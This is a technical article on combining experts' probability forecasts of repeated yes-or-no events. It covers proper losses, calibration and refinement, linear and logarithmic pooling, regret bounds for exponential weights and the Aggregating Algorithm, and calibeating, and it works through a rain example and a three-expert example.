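# Combining experts' probability forecasts of repeated yes-or-no events: rules, guarantees and assumptions

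## The forecasting problem, the losses and the benchmarks

Forecast aggregation combines several probabilities for the same event, stated by different people or models, into a single probability. Statisticians, economists, meteorologists and computer scientists all work on it, because it is needed wherever informed sources disagree. In an example from *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017), AccuWeather put the chance of rain on one Friday in Tel Aviv at 77%, Yahoo at 60% and the Weather Channel at 90%. Although all three services had sound models and reliable data, it was unclear which forecast to plan by. The same problem arises with doctors' prognoses, bookmakers' odds and neural networks that classify the same picture.

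In the repeated version of the problem, the same experts forecast a series of yes-or-no events, and each outcome usually becomes known before the next forecast. The aggregator can therefore learn from the experts' track records. How much this helps depends on what we assume about the experts and how demanding the benchmark is.

### The protocol

There are N experts and T rounds. Round t runs as follows.

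1. Each expert i reports a probability p_i,t that the event will happen.
2. The aggregator, who has seen these N reports and everything from earlier rounds, reports a probability p_t.
3. The outcome y_t becomes known: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not.
4. The aggregator and every expert incur a loss, which goes onto their running totals.

The whole list of reports in one round is the forecast profile.

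Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, write the protocol in this form and call whoever chooses the outcomes Reality. The outcomes need not follow any probability law, and the guarantee must hold for every sequence of reports and outcomes. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, likewise allow an adversary who coordinates the reports with the outcomes. Guarantees of this kind hold even when experts are foolish or dishonest.

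Small changes to the protocol alter what an aggregator can achieve. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, make the aggregator choose each expert's weight before seeing the reports. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, also study an aggregator who never learns the outcomes. Arieli and colleagues allow only one round, so the aggregator has no record to learn from.

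### Brier loss and log loss

A loss turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and lower is better. Brier loss, which goes back to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on verifying weather forecasts, is the squared error:

Brier loss = (p − y)²

A forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who always claims ignorance scores 0.25. Some authors, including Vovk and Zhdanov, add the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.

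Log loss is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. A forecast of 50% has a log loss of ln 2, about 0.693. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than Brier loss does. If the event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier loss is 0.980 and the log loss is 4.6. For a forecast of 0.1%, they are 0.998 and 6.9, and for a forecast of zero, the Brier loss is 1 and the log loss is infinite. Log loss therefore suits problems in which the difference between "unlikely" and "almost impossible" matters, but it makes worst-case guarantees much harder to obtain because one bad round can outweigh all the others.

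Both losses are proper: a forecaster who wants a low expected loss does best by reporting the probability they believe. For Brier loss the algebra is short. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term depends on the report. It vanishes at p = q. Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers paying a forecaster the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain earns 0.54 on average by saying so, and 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun.

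Proper losses also arise from practical decisions. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, point out that if someone always takes the best action for the forecast they are given, their loss is proper, because a correct forecast leads to the action with the highest expected payoff.

### Calibration and refinement

An expert is calibrated if, for every probability p the expert forecasts, the event happens in a fraction p of the rounds with that forecast. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which a calibrated expert forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

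A calibrated record does not prove expertise. In an example that Foster and Hart use, it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier loss of zero and the second a loss of 0.25. Foster and Vohra also proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes by randomizing in the right way.

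What separates the two forecasters is how they sort the days. Put all rounds with the same forecast value into one bin. If the forecast in a bin is x and the event happens in a fraction f of its rounds, the average Brier loss in the bin is

(x − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures how wrong the label on the bin is. The second is the variance of the outcomes inside the bin, and it stays the same whatever the label. Averaging over bins, with each bin weighted by its number of rounds, gives

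average loss = refinement + calibration error

where refinement is the average of f(1 − f) and calibration error the average of (x − f)². A forecaster who says 75% on the odd days and 25% on the even ones sorts them perfectly and labels them badly. That forecaster's refinement is zero, and the whole loss of 1/16 is calibration error.

The decomposition dates from work by Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972), and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). Foster and Hart (2026) give a short proof that it holds for every proper loss. In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) write out the version for log loss. In that version, refinement is the average entropy of the bins, −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f). Calibration error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequency f and the forecast x, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree.

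Refinement is also the loss an expert would have after perfect recalibration in hindsight, and this interpretation matters more for aggregation. Suppose someone who knows all the outcomes may replace each of the expert's forecast values with a new one. The best replacement for each value is the observed frequency f, so if it rained on only 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, every "70%" becomes "40%". The loss that remains after these replacements is the refinement.

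Refinement doesn't measure skill when an expert never repeats a forecast. If the forecasts always differ, even as slightly as 71.3% and 71.4%, each round has its own bin, so every bin has zero variance and refinement is zero regardless of skill. Foster and Hart therefore require the number of distinct forecasts to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. An aggregator can ensure this by rounding the experts' forecasts.

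### The linear and the logarithmic pool

The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

p = w_1 p_1 + … + w_N p_N

with weights that are not negative and sum to one. The logarithmic pool averages log odds instead,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w_1 ln(p_1/(1 − p_1)) + … + w_N ln(p_N/(1 − p_N))

and then turns the result back into a probability. For moderate reports the choice hardly matters. With equal weights, reports of 50% and 70% give 60% under the linear pool and 60.4% under the logarithmic one.

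The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling matters a great deal when one expert is nearly certain. Suppose two experts report 0.1% and 50%. The linear pool gives about 25%. In log odds the reports are −6.9 and 0, which average to −3.45, so the logarithmic pool gives about 3%. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the lower figure, arguing that a calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have strong evidence, whereas a report of 50% is no evidence either way. This defence requires the expert to be calibrated, or close to it. Under log loss, the 3% forecast has the lower expected loss as long as the true probability is below about 11%. If events that this expert rates at 0.1% happen one time in five, the 25% forecast is better.

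The case for log odds as a scale comes from Bayes' rule. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an event by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not happen. The evidence therefore adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the starting probability. Neyman observes that if the experts share a starting probability, the logarithmic pool is the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence has the average strength of theirs. One cannot tell from the experts' reports alone whether to average their evidence or add it up.

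### The evidence behind the reports

Neyman illustrates the point with a coin of unknown bias, every bias from 0 to 1 being equally likely. Two experts forecast whether tomorrow's toss will land heads. Each has seen one earlier toss come up heads, and each reports 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 3/4, higher than either report. Both pools return 2/3 in both cases. (Simply adding the evidence in log odds would overshoot, to 4/5. The two tosses are independent once the bias is fixed, but not once tomorrow's outcome is.)

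The aggregator does not know the information structure, which is the joint distribution of the event and the private evidence, or signals, that the experts see. In the model of Arieli and colleagues, the outcome and the signals s_1, …, s_N are drawn together from this distribution, and expert i reports the probability of the event given s_i. Experts in this model are honest, and they are calibrated however little they know. The fully informed forecast is the probability of the event given all the signals, computed by someone who also knows the information structure. Arieli and colleagues call this person the omniscient expert and note that no aggregator could face a stricter standard.

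Even an aggregator who knows the information structure may be unable to meet the standard. In one of their examples, each of two experts sees a private signal that takes two values with equal probability, and the event happens exactly when the signals differ. Neither signal alone gives any information about the event, so both experts always report 50%. Someone who sees both signals can achieve a loss of zero, but an aggregator who sees only the reports can do no better than 0.25. The best forecast given the experts' signals is therefore a different standard from the best forecast given their reports.

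### Rain in three groups of days

One example from Guo, Li and Mu serves to compare the standards. The days fall into three groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 says | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expert 2 says | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of days with rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both experts are calibrated. Expert 1 forecasts 1/3 on groups A and B. It rains on 2/3 of the days in A and on none in B, which averages to 1/3. Expert 1 forecasts 2/3 on group C, where it rains on 2/3 of the days. The same check works for expert 2 with A and C exchanged.

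Guo and colleagues present the groups as the first, middle and last third of the period, but it is better to shuffle the days. Shuffling changes neither the experts' calibration nor any of the average losses below, because these depend only on how often each profile occurs. It also makes learning easier, because an aggregator who saw group A in one unbroken block would go through a third of the period before seeing how that profile fits with the others. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues assume that the profiles are drawn at random when they analyse an aggregator who never sees outcomes.

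Neither expert alone can tell group B, where it never rains, from one of the rainy groups. Someone who sees both reports can, because group B is the only group where both experts say 1/3. The example is special in that the three rain frequencies follow from the experts' calibration alone, without any observed outcomes.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a forecaster or rule whose total loss we compare with the aggregator's. The main candidates in the rain example have the following average losses per day.

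| Benchmark | Forecast in A, B, C | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 0.247 | 0.687 |
| Best single expert (expert 1 shown) | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.637 |
| Best single expert after recalibration | 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.637 |
| Best weighted average | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.204 | 0.597 |
| Frequency given both reports | 2/3, 0, 2/3 | 0.148 | 0.424 |

The base rate is the overall share of rainy days, 4/9, and a forecaster who always predicts it has a Brier loss of 4/9 × 5/9 = 0.247. Each expert has a loss of 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222 in every bin. Recalibrating the experts' forecasts would not reduce this loss, because their calibration error is already zero.

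Suppose the weighted average gives expert 1 weight w and expert 2 weight 1 − w. Its forecasts are then (2 − w)/3 in group A, 1/3 in group B and (1 + w)/3 in group C. Their squared distances from the true frequencies are w²/9, 1/9 and (1 − w)²/9, so equal weights minimize the average loss, at 11/54, or about 0.204. The logarithmic pool does no better here, because its forecasts in A and C also sum to one, so its best weights are equal and it gives the same forecasts of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

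The forecaster who uses the frequency given both reports incurs loss only from the unavoidable uncertainty in groups A and C. That loss averages 2/9 on the two thirds of days in those groups, so the average over all days is 0.148.

The equal-weight average is 1/2 in both rainy groups and 1/3 in the dry one, so it sorts the days as well as the reports allow. Its refinement is 0.148, and the other 0.056 of its loss is calibration error, because it forecasts 1/2 where rain falls on 2/3 of the days and 1/3 where it never rains. Averaging the forecasts of two calibrated experts has therefore produced an uncalibrated forecast. Guo and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) for the general result that linear pools of calibrated forecasts are usually uncalibrated.

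These differences also affect decisions. Suppose a person prepares for rain whenever the forecast exceeds 1/2, and makes a mistake by preparing on a dry day or failing to prepare on a rainy one. If they follow either expert alone, they are wrong on a third of days, and no other rule based only on that expert's report does better. They are wrong on two-ninths of days if their forecast is the frequency of rain given both reports.

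Some of these benchmarks are stricter than others whatever the data. The best weighted average never has a higher loss than the best expert, since it can put all the weight on that expert. Recalibrating an expert in hindsight never increases that expert's loss. The best function of the whole forecast profile is at least as good as all of these, as Foster and Hart note, because selecting, relabelling and averaging are all functions of the profile. Whether the recalibrated expert or the weighted average has the lower loss depends on the data. In the rain example, the average does. If instead every expert said 25% on each rainy day and 75% on each dry one, any weighted average would have a loss of 0.5625, while recalibration would reduce the loss to zero.

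The strictest benchmark requires a long record. Five experts who each round to the nearest ten percent can produce 11⁵ = 161,051 different profiles. In a record shorter than that, most of the profiles that occur will appear only once or twice, so the frequency given the profile reflects chance more than the weather.

Regret is the aggregator's total loss minus the benchmark's, and an aggregator has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. Regret can be negative. In the rain example, the equal-weight average's loss is 0.019 a day lower than the best expert's. A proof of no regret against one benchmark does not establish no regret against a stricter one. Suppose an aggregator copies expert 1 for 2,700 days and has a total Brier loss of 600, the same as the best expert's. Its regret against the best expert is zero. The best weighted average would have lost 550, and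 forecasting the event's frequency given both reports would have lost 400, so regret against these benchmarks is 50 and 200, and both figures grow in proportion to the number of days.

Researchers disagree about which benchmark an aggregator should meet and what must be assumed to meet it. An aggregator with Brier loss can match the best expert on any sequence, so researchers who want guarantees without assumptions often start with that benchmark. Others use the recalibrated expert, because they think a miscalibrated forecast still contains useful information. Neyman and Roughgarden aim to match the logarithmic pool with the best weights under log loss, which requires calibrated experts. Researchers who use the fully informed forecast as the benchmark must restrict how the experts' evidence is related. Arieli and colleagues show that without any such restriction, no one-round rule has a better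 worst case than always answering 50%.

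## Matching the best single expert without assumptions

An aggregator can do almost as well as the best expert on any sequence of reports and outcomes, even if the experts copy one another or share a mistaken model. But if every expert forecasts badly, the aggregator will too.

Assumptions about forecasters are hard to check. Even if a long record shows that an expert has been calibrated, the expert may not stay calibrated when the climate or the market changes. Correlation between the experts' evidence is even harder to judge, since two reports of 2/3 can come from one coin toss or from two. A guarantee without assumptions avoids these questions because it concerns only the reports and outcomes that actually occur. Helmbold, Haussler and colleagues took this approach in the conference version of *How to Use Expert Advice*, analysing the worst case and assuming nothing about how the outcomes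 arise.

### From weighted votes to weighted probabilities

Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, trace the problem to work by Hannan and Cover in the 1950s and 1960s. The weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1989, handles experts who answer only yes or no. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The aggregator gives the answer with more weight behind it and then halves the weight of each expert who was wrong.

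A short calculation limits the aggregator's mistakes. Whenever the aggregator is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M. An expert who has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total, and therefore

M ≤ 2.41 m + 3.48 ln N

This guarantee is weak. If the best expert is wrong 20% of the time, the aggregator may be wrong 48% of the time. No rule that must answer yes or no outright can reduce the factor of 2.41 below 2. If one expert always says yes and another always says no, an adversary who knows the rule can make it wrong in every round, while one of the two experts is wrong at most half of the time.

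The aggregator can avoid this problem by choosing an answer at random or by stating a probability. Helmbold and colleagues showed that, with random answers, the smallest achievable gap between the aggregator's expected number of mistakes and the best expert's number is on the order of the square root of the latter. In 1990 Vovk published the Aggregating Algorithm, which combines probabilities and works with many different losses. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice* (1995), studied how small its worst-case regret can be when outcomes are binary. Freund and Schapire's Hedge algorithm (1997) needs the least information, because the aggregator learns only how much each expert lost. It follows one expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the experts' weights.

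### Exponential weights, round by round

The Aggregating Algorithm and Hedge use the same update. After each round, the aggregator multiplies expert i's weight by

e^(−η × expert i's loss in that round)

and rescales the weights to sum to one. The number η is the learning rate, and a higher η shifts weight faster. Because the factors multiply, an expert's weight depends only on the starting weight and the total loss so far.

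The arithmetic is easy with log loss and η = 1, because the factor e^(−loss) is then the probability the expert gave to what happened, and the combined forecast is the weighted average of the reports. The table shows three rounds with three experts, Ana, Ben and Carla.

| Round | Weights (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Reports | Combined forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 90%, 60%, 30% | 60% | yes |
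| 2 | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 80%, 50%, 20% | 60% | no |
| 3 | 0.250, 0.417, 0.333 | 80%, 60%, 30% | 55% | yes |
| Afterwards | 0.364, 0.455, 0.182 | | | |

In round 1 the event happens, so the aggregator multiplies the weights by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The results are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which it rescales to 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167. In round 2 the event does not happen, and the factors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After rescaling, Ana's weight is halved because she was confident and wrong, while Carla's weight is doubled. Over the three rounds, Ana's log loss is 1.94, Ben's is 1.71 and Carla's is 2.63. The aggregator's log loss is 2.02, so its regret against Ben, the best expert, is 0.31.

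### Why the regret under log loss is at most ln N

Ana gave the whole record of yes, no, yes a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144. Ben gave it 0.180 and Carla 0.072. The average of the three is 0.132, which is also the product of the aggregator's own probabilities, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.55.

The two figures agree because the rule is Bayesian updating. Imagine that someone picks one expert at random, each with probability 1/N, and that this expert's reports are the true probabilities. After each outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of having picked expert i by the probability that i gave to the outcome. That is exactly the weight update above, and the weighted average of the reports is the Bayesian forecast for the next event. The product of these forecasts is therefore the probability of the whole record under the random choice:

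P = (P_1 + … + P_N)/N ≥ P_i/N

where P_i is the probability that expert i gave to the record. Total log loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so

aggregator's total loss ≤ expert i's total loss + ln N

for every expert i and any number of rounds. The aggregator does not have to believe that anyone picked an expert at random. That story is a way of computing forecasts, and the inequality holds whether or not any expert's reports are true probabilities.

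Under log loss, the Aggregating Algorithm reduces to Bayesian updating, an observation that Reid, Frongillo and Williamson (2014) credit to Vovk in *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating*. The starting weights need not be equal. If expert i starts with weight π_i, the same proof gives a regret of at most ln(1/π_i) against that expert. An aggregator who gives a trusted expert half the starting weight has a regret of at most ln 2, about 0.69, against that expert, but the bounds for the other experts are larger.

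The bound holds even when an expert's log loss is infinite. If Carla gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs, her weight drops to zero permanently, but the aggregator's loss stays finite as long as another expert with positive weight gave that outcome a positive probability.

No other rule can do better in general. Suppose there are eight experts and three rounds, and each expert is certain of a different one of the eight possible sequences of outcomes. The aggregator's probabilities for the eight sequences add up to one, so at least one sequence gets 1/8 or less. If that sequence occurs, the aggregator loses at least ln 8, while the expert who predicted it loses nothing.

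### Mixable losses

Under Brier loss, e^(−loss) is no longer the probability of anything, so the Bayesian proof fails. Vovk found the property that replaces it. For weights w_i and reports p_i, define the exponential average of the experts' losses if the outcome is y as

m(y) = −(1/η) ln(w_1 e^(−η ℓ(p_1, y)) + … + w_N e^(−η ℓ(p_N, y)))

where ℓ(p, y) is the loss of forecast p. A loss is mixable with learning rate η if, for all weights and reports, some single forecast p has ℓ(p, 0) ≤ m(0) and ℓ(p, 1) ≤ m(1). The aggregator must choose p before knowing which outcome will occur, so both inequalities have to hold at once.

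The general bound follows by adding up the rounds. Let W be the average over the experts of e^(−η × total loss so far), which starts at 1. In each round, m(y) for the actual outcome is −1/η times the change in ln W. The aggregator's loss is no larger than m(y), so after T rounds the aggregator's total is at most −(1/η) ln W. Since W is at least 1/N times any single expert's term,

regret ≤ (ln N)/η

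Brier loss for yes-or-no events is mixable for η up to 2. As the forecast p varies from 0 to 1, the point (e^(−ηp²), e^(−η(1−p)²)) traces a curve. No weighted average of the experts' points may lie beyond this curve, because no single forecast could match it, so the curve must bulge outwards. Differentiating shows that this requires 2η ≤ 1/(p(1 − p)) for every p. The condition is tightest at p = 1/2, where it gives η ≤ 2. With η = 2, the regret is at most (ln N)/2.

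V'yugin and Trunov (2021), in *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence*, give an explicit forecast that works. With η = 2 it is

p = 1/2 + (m(0) − m(1))/2

Suppose that an expert with weight 0.9 says 100% and an expert with weight 0.1 says 0%. Then m(0) is 0.753 and m(1) is 0.045, and the formula gives a forecast of 85.4%. Its Brier loss is 0.729 if the event doesn't happen and 0.021 if it does, so it meets both conditions, as would any forecast from 78.8% to 86.7%. The weighted average, 90%, doesn't meet them because its loss would be 0.81 if the event didn't happen, which is more than m(0).

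From Ana, Ben and Carla's forecasts, this rule produces combined forecasts of 57.9%, 57.8% and 54.8%. Its total Brier loss is 0.717 and Ben's is 0.570, so the regret is 0.147, below the bound of (ln 3)/2 = 0.549.

No aggregator can guarantee a smaller constant over an unlimited number of rounds. Vovk and Zhdanov include a proof by Chris Watkins that the smallest constant for N experts is exactly (ln N)/η, where η is the highest learning rate at which the loss is mixable. If the loss is not mixable, no constant bound exists. Watkins starts from an earlier theorem of Vovk's, which establishes the limit for sufficiently large groups of experts. Suppose an aggregator could guarantee a regret, a, below this limit for ten experts. It could then handle a hundred experts by combining the forecasts within ten groups of ten and then combining the ten results. Each level adds at most a, so the regret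 against the best of the hundred is at most 2a. A thousand experts would need three levels, for a regret of at most 3a. The limit is proportional to ln N, so it also doubles for a hundred experts and triples for a thousand. The aggregator would therefore still beat the limit in arbitrarily large groups, which contradicts Vovk's theorem.

### What plain averaging costs

Many aggregators prefer a weighted average to V'yugin and Trunov's formula. A weighted average achieves the same kind of bound if the loss is exp-concave, meaning that e^(−ηℓ(p, y)) is a concave function of the forecast p for each outcome. A concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function's values, so the average forecast meets both conditions for mixability.

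Log loss passes this test at η = 1, because e^(−loss) is a straight line in p. Brier loss passes only up to η = 1/2, because the second derivative of e^(−ηx²), where x = p − y, has the same sign as 2ηx² − 1, and x² can be as large as 1. The bound for the weighted average under Brier loss is therefore 2 ln N, four times the bound for the Aggregating Algorithm.

Actual losses may differ much less than these guarantees. On bookmakers' forecasts, Vovk and Zhdanov also tested a weighted average that used the Aggregating Algorithm's faster learning rate, and it did about as well despite lacking the guarantee.

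### Losses that are not mixable

Some losses, such as the 0/1 loss and the absolute loss |p − y|, have no curvature to exploit. The 0/1 loss counts wrong decisions, such as those someone makes when using a forecast to decide whether to prepare for rain. Vovk showed that this loss is not mixable for any η, a result that *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) includes among its examples. The absolute loss is convex but not proper.

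For any convex loss between 0 and 1, the weighted average still has a guarantee. Convexity means that the loss of the average forecast is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses. That average exceeds the exponential average m(y) by at most η/8, so the total regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

A high learning rate makes the second term large and a low one makes the first term large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), and it gives

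regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

Hedge follows one expert at random instead of averaging reports, so the same bound holds for its expected regret even when losses are not convex. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), one of several that present Hedge with a fixed learning rate, has a simpler proof with a bound twice as large. The aggregator must know T in advance to choose this η. One remedy is to guess T and start again with twice the guess whenever the number of events exceeds it. Calder and Drenska describe a better one, an algorithm that Cai and colleagues published in 2026. It does not require T in advance, and its bound at every moment approaches √(T ln N / 2) as the number of experts grows.

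Coin tosses show why the square root is unavoidable. Let ten experts each say 0% or 100% at random for 100 rounds, and let a fair coin toss decide the event in each round. Under absolute loss, every aggregator and every expert has an expected loss of 50, but the luckiest of the ten experts loses only about 42.3 on average. The average regret is therefore about 7.7, so for any aggregator some sequence must produce at least that much. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*, prove a lower bound of this kind for finite N and T. With many experts and rounds, it approaches √(T ln N / 2), so the constant in the upper bound cannot be improved.

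The same coin tosses are harmless under Brier loss, since an aggregator who says 50% every time loses 25 over the 100 rounds, far less than the luckiest expert's 42.3. Because Brier loss is curved, a forecaster gains by staying between confident experts who disagree, which makes a constant regret possible.

The square-root bound is somewhat loose for small groups. The values that Calder and Drenska report for five experts imply a worst-case regret of about 0.69√T in long games, whereas the formula gives 0.90√T. Nobody has an exact value for six or more experts, but Calder and Drenska proved that the worst opponent there cannot use one fixed pattern based on the experts' current ranking, which rules out the simplest candidate solutions.

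### How large the bounds are

The table gives the bounds for ten experts, in units of total loss.

| Loss | Rule | Bound | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Aggregating Algorithm, η = 2 | (ln N)/2 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Log | Bayesian mixture, η = 1 | ln N | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Brier | Weighted average, η = 1/2 | 2 ln N | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Any convex loss from 0 to 1 | Weighted average, η set for T | √(T ln N / 2) | 10.7 | 107 |

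Someone who says 50% every time has a Brier loss of 25 over 100 rounds, so a regret of 1.15 is small by comparison, but 10.7 is not. The Aggregating Algorithm needs about 115 rounds to bring the guaranteed regret below 0.01 per round, and the general rule needs about 11,500.

An aggregator who does not know which loss matters can keep regret low under several at once. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, do this with a method they call defensive forecasting. For each expert and each loss, the aggregator keeps a score, e^(η × regret so far), which starts at 1 and uses an η specific to that loss. In every round the aggregator chooses a forecast that cannot increase the average score, whatever the outcome. Chernov and Vovk prove that such a forecast exists if the losses are proper and mixable. With N experts and M losses, no score can then exceed NM, so the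 regret under each loss is at most ln(NM)/η. With ten experts, covering log loss and Brier loss together raises the bound from 2.30 to 3.00 for log loss and from 1.15 to 1.50 for Brier loss. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) extends the idea to every mixable proper loss at once, but the regret then grows roughly as T^(1/3) over T rounds.

### Setting the weights of a pool by regret

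Regret bounds are also relevant to an older question in philosophy and statistics, how to choose the weights of a linear pool. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring* (2018), begin with three conditions on a pooling rule. The rule must accept any coherent probabilities, ignore the order of the experts, and give each proposition a probability that depends only on the experts' probabilities for that proposition. They cite theorems that derive the linear pool from these conditions, but the conditions don't determine its weights. They propose basing the weights on past success, because the pool's average loss will then approach the best expert's.

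In Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz's main rule, an expert's weight is proportional to the pool's average loss to date minus the expert's. Experts who have done worse than the pool get no weight, and if nobody has done better, all get equal weights. For any convex loss between 0 and 1, the regret per round with N experts is at most √(N/t) after t rounds. With ten experts and 100 rounds, this bound is 0.32, which is no help under Brier loss because always forecasting 50% loses only 0.25 a round. They note that exponential weights have better bounds. Under Brier loss, the exponentially weighted average with η = 1/2 has a bound of 0.046 for the same number of experts and rounds.

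If an event has three or more possible outcomes and the aggregator sets separate weights for each outcome, the combined probabilities may not add up to one. For example, one expert may have the best record on "win" and another on "draw". If the first is certain of a win and the second of a draw, the pool gives both outcomes a probability of 100%. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one can destroy the no-regret guarantee. The solution is to average each expert's loss over all outcomes and give the expert a single weight. Yes-or-no events under Brier loss do not have this problem, because an expert's error on "rain" always equals the error on "no rain".

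The argument is a good reason to weight experts by their records, but a weaker reason to pool linearly. Read literally, the condition about order permits only equal weights, so it has to mean that experts with the same record get the same weight. With only two outcomes, the equal-weight logarithmic pool also satisfies the conditions, except when one expert says 0% and another says 100%. And the best guarantee under Brier loss comes from V'yugin and Trunov's formula, which does not average the reports with the experts' weights.

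### The rain example and the defenders' reply

Over 2,700 days of the rain example, the best expert's total Brier loss is 600 (0.222 a day), while forecasting the frequency of rain given both reports gives a loss of 400 (0.148 a day). The Aggregating Algorithm guarantees a total loss of at most 600.35. This is at most 0.35 more than the best expert's loss, but it could be about 200 more than the loss achievable by using both reports.

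The algorithm does not close this gap by itself. On every day in groups A and C, one expert's loss is 4/9 and the other's is 1/9, so the difference between their total losses changes by 1/3. If the days come in random order, this difference drifts up and down. Once it reaches 3, the leader has about 400 times the other's weight, and the aggregator nearly copies the leader. The share of days with nearly equal weights shrinks as the record grows, so the average loss approaches 0.222. A fixed average with equal weights has a lower loss, 0.204. Exponential weights are good at selecting an expert, but here both experts are equally good and the useful information comes from combining their reports.

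Guo and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that the best-expert benchmark is natural for an aggregator who has to select one expert but less convincing for one who sees all the reports and can combine them. Others object that a single expert for the whole record is a low standard if the best expert changes. *AdaWeather* (2026), a method for mixing weather forecasts, uses the best fixed weighted average as its benchmark instead.

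Defenders can reply that a stricter benchmark often requires assumptions that may fail. Someone who has not seen the outcomes can infer that it never rains in group B only by trusting that both experts are calibrated. If they are not, and it rains on a third of those days, a forecast of zero has a Brier loss of 0.333 in group B, while either expert's forecast of 1/3 has 0.222. Under log loss, a forecast of zero has infinite loss on the first rainy day. Guo and colleagues also prove that an aggregator who never sees outcomes cannot meet their benchmark without assuming that the profiles are drawn at random. This reply is weaker when the aggregator does see the outcomes. With only three profiles, the aggregator can easily learn from the record how often it rains after each, without trusting the experts.

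The proofs allow an "expert" to be a rule that uses the other experts' reports, so the best-expert guarantee can cover such rules too. Adding the rule "forecast 0% if both experts forecast 1/3, and 2/3 otherwise" as a third expert raises the bound on regret from 0.35 to 0.55. The aggregator's total loss over 2,700 days is then at most 400.55 if the rule works, and at most 0.55 more than the loss of the better original expert if it fails.

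Treating combining rules as experts works well when someone can name a few promising rules in advance, but it is much less useful for searching through every possible rule. Five experts who round to the nearest ten percent can produce 161,051 profiles. If the aggregator treats every rule that assigns one of the same eleven percentages to each profile as an expert, there are 11^161,051 rules and the bound on regret is about 193,000. A constant forecast of 50% would lose that much in about 770,000 rounds.

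## Recalibrating experts while combining them

With exponential weights, an expert's weight depends only on past losses, so an overconfident expert can lose nearly all of it even when nobody else sorts events as well. Suppose an expert says 90% for events that happen 60% of the time. The average Brier loss on those events is

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

Replacing every "90%" with "60%" would reduce the loss to 0.24. The reduction of 0.09 is the expert's calibration error, (0.9 − 0.6)². The same replacement would reduce the average log loss from 0.984 to 0.673.

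The aggregator has to learn the 60% while forecasting. Foster and Hart call this calibeating. An aggregator calibeats an expert if, on every sequence of reports and outcomes, its average loss is at most the expert's refinement plus an excess that goes to zero as T grows. The expert's refinement is the average loss the expert would have had after perfect recalibration in hindsight.

### Calibration without knowledge

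Calibration would be a simpler requirement for the aggregator, but a forecaster can meet it without knowing anything about the events. By Foster and Vohra's theorem, a forecaster using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes can bring its expected calibration error below any positive tolerance in the long run.

The forecaster has to randomize. Otherwise an adversary can work out each forecast in advance and make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which leaves the forecasts miscalibrated. If the forecaster randomizes, the adversary may know the method but not the result of each random draw in advance.

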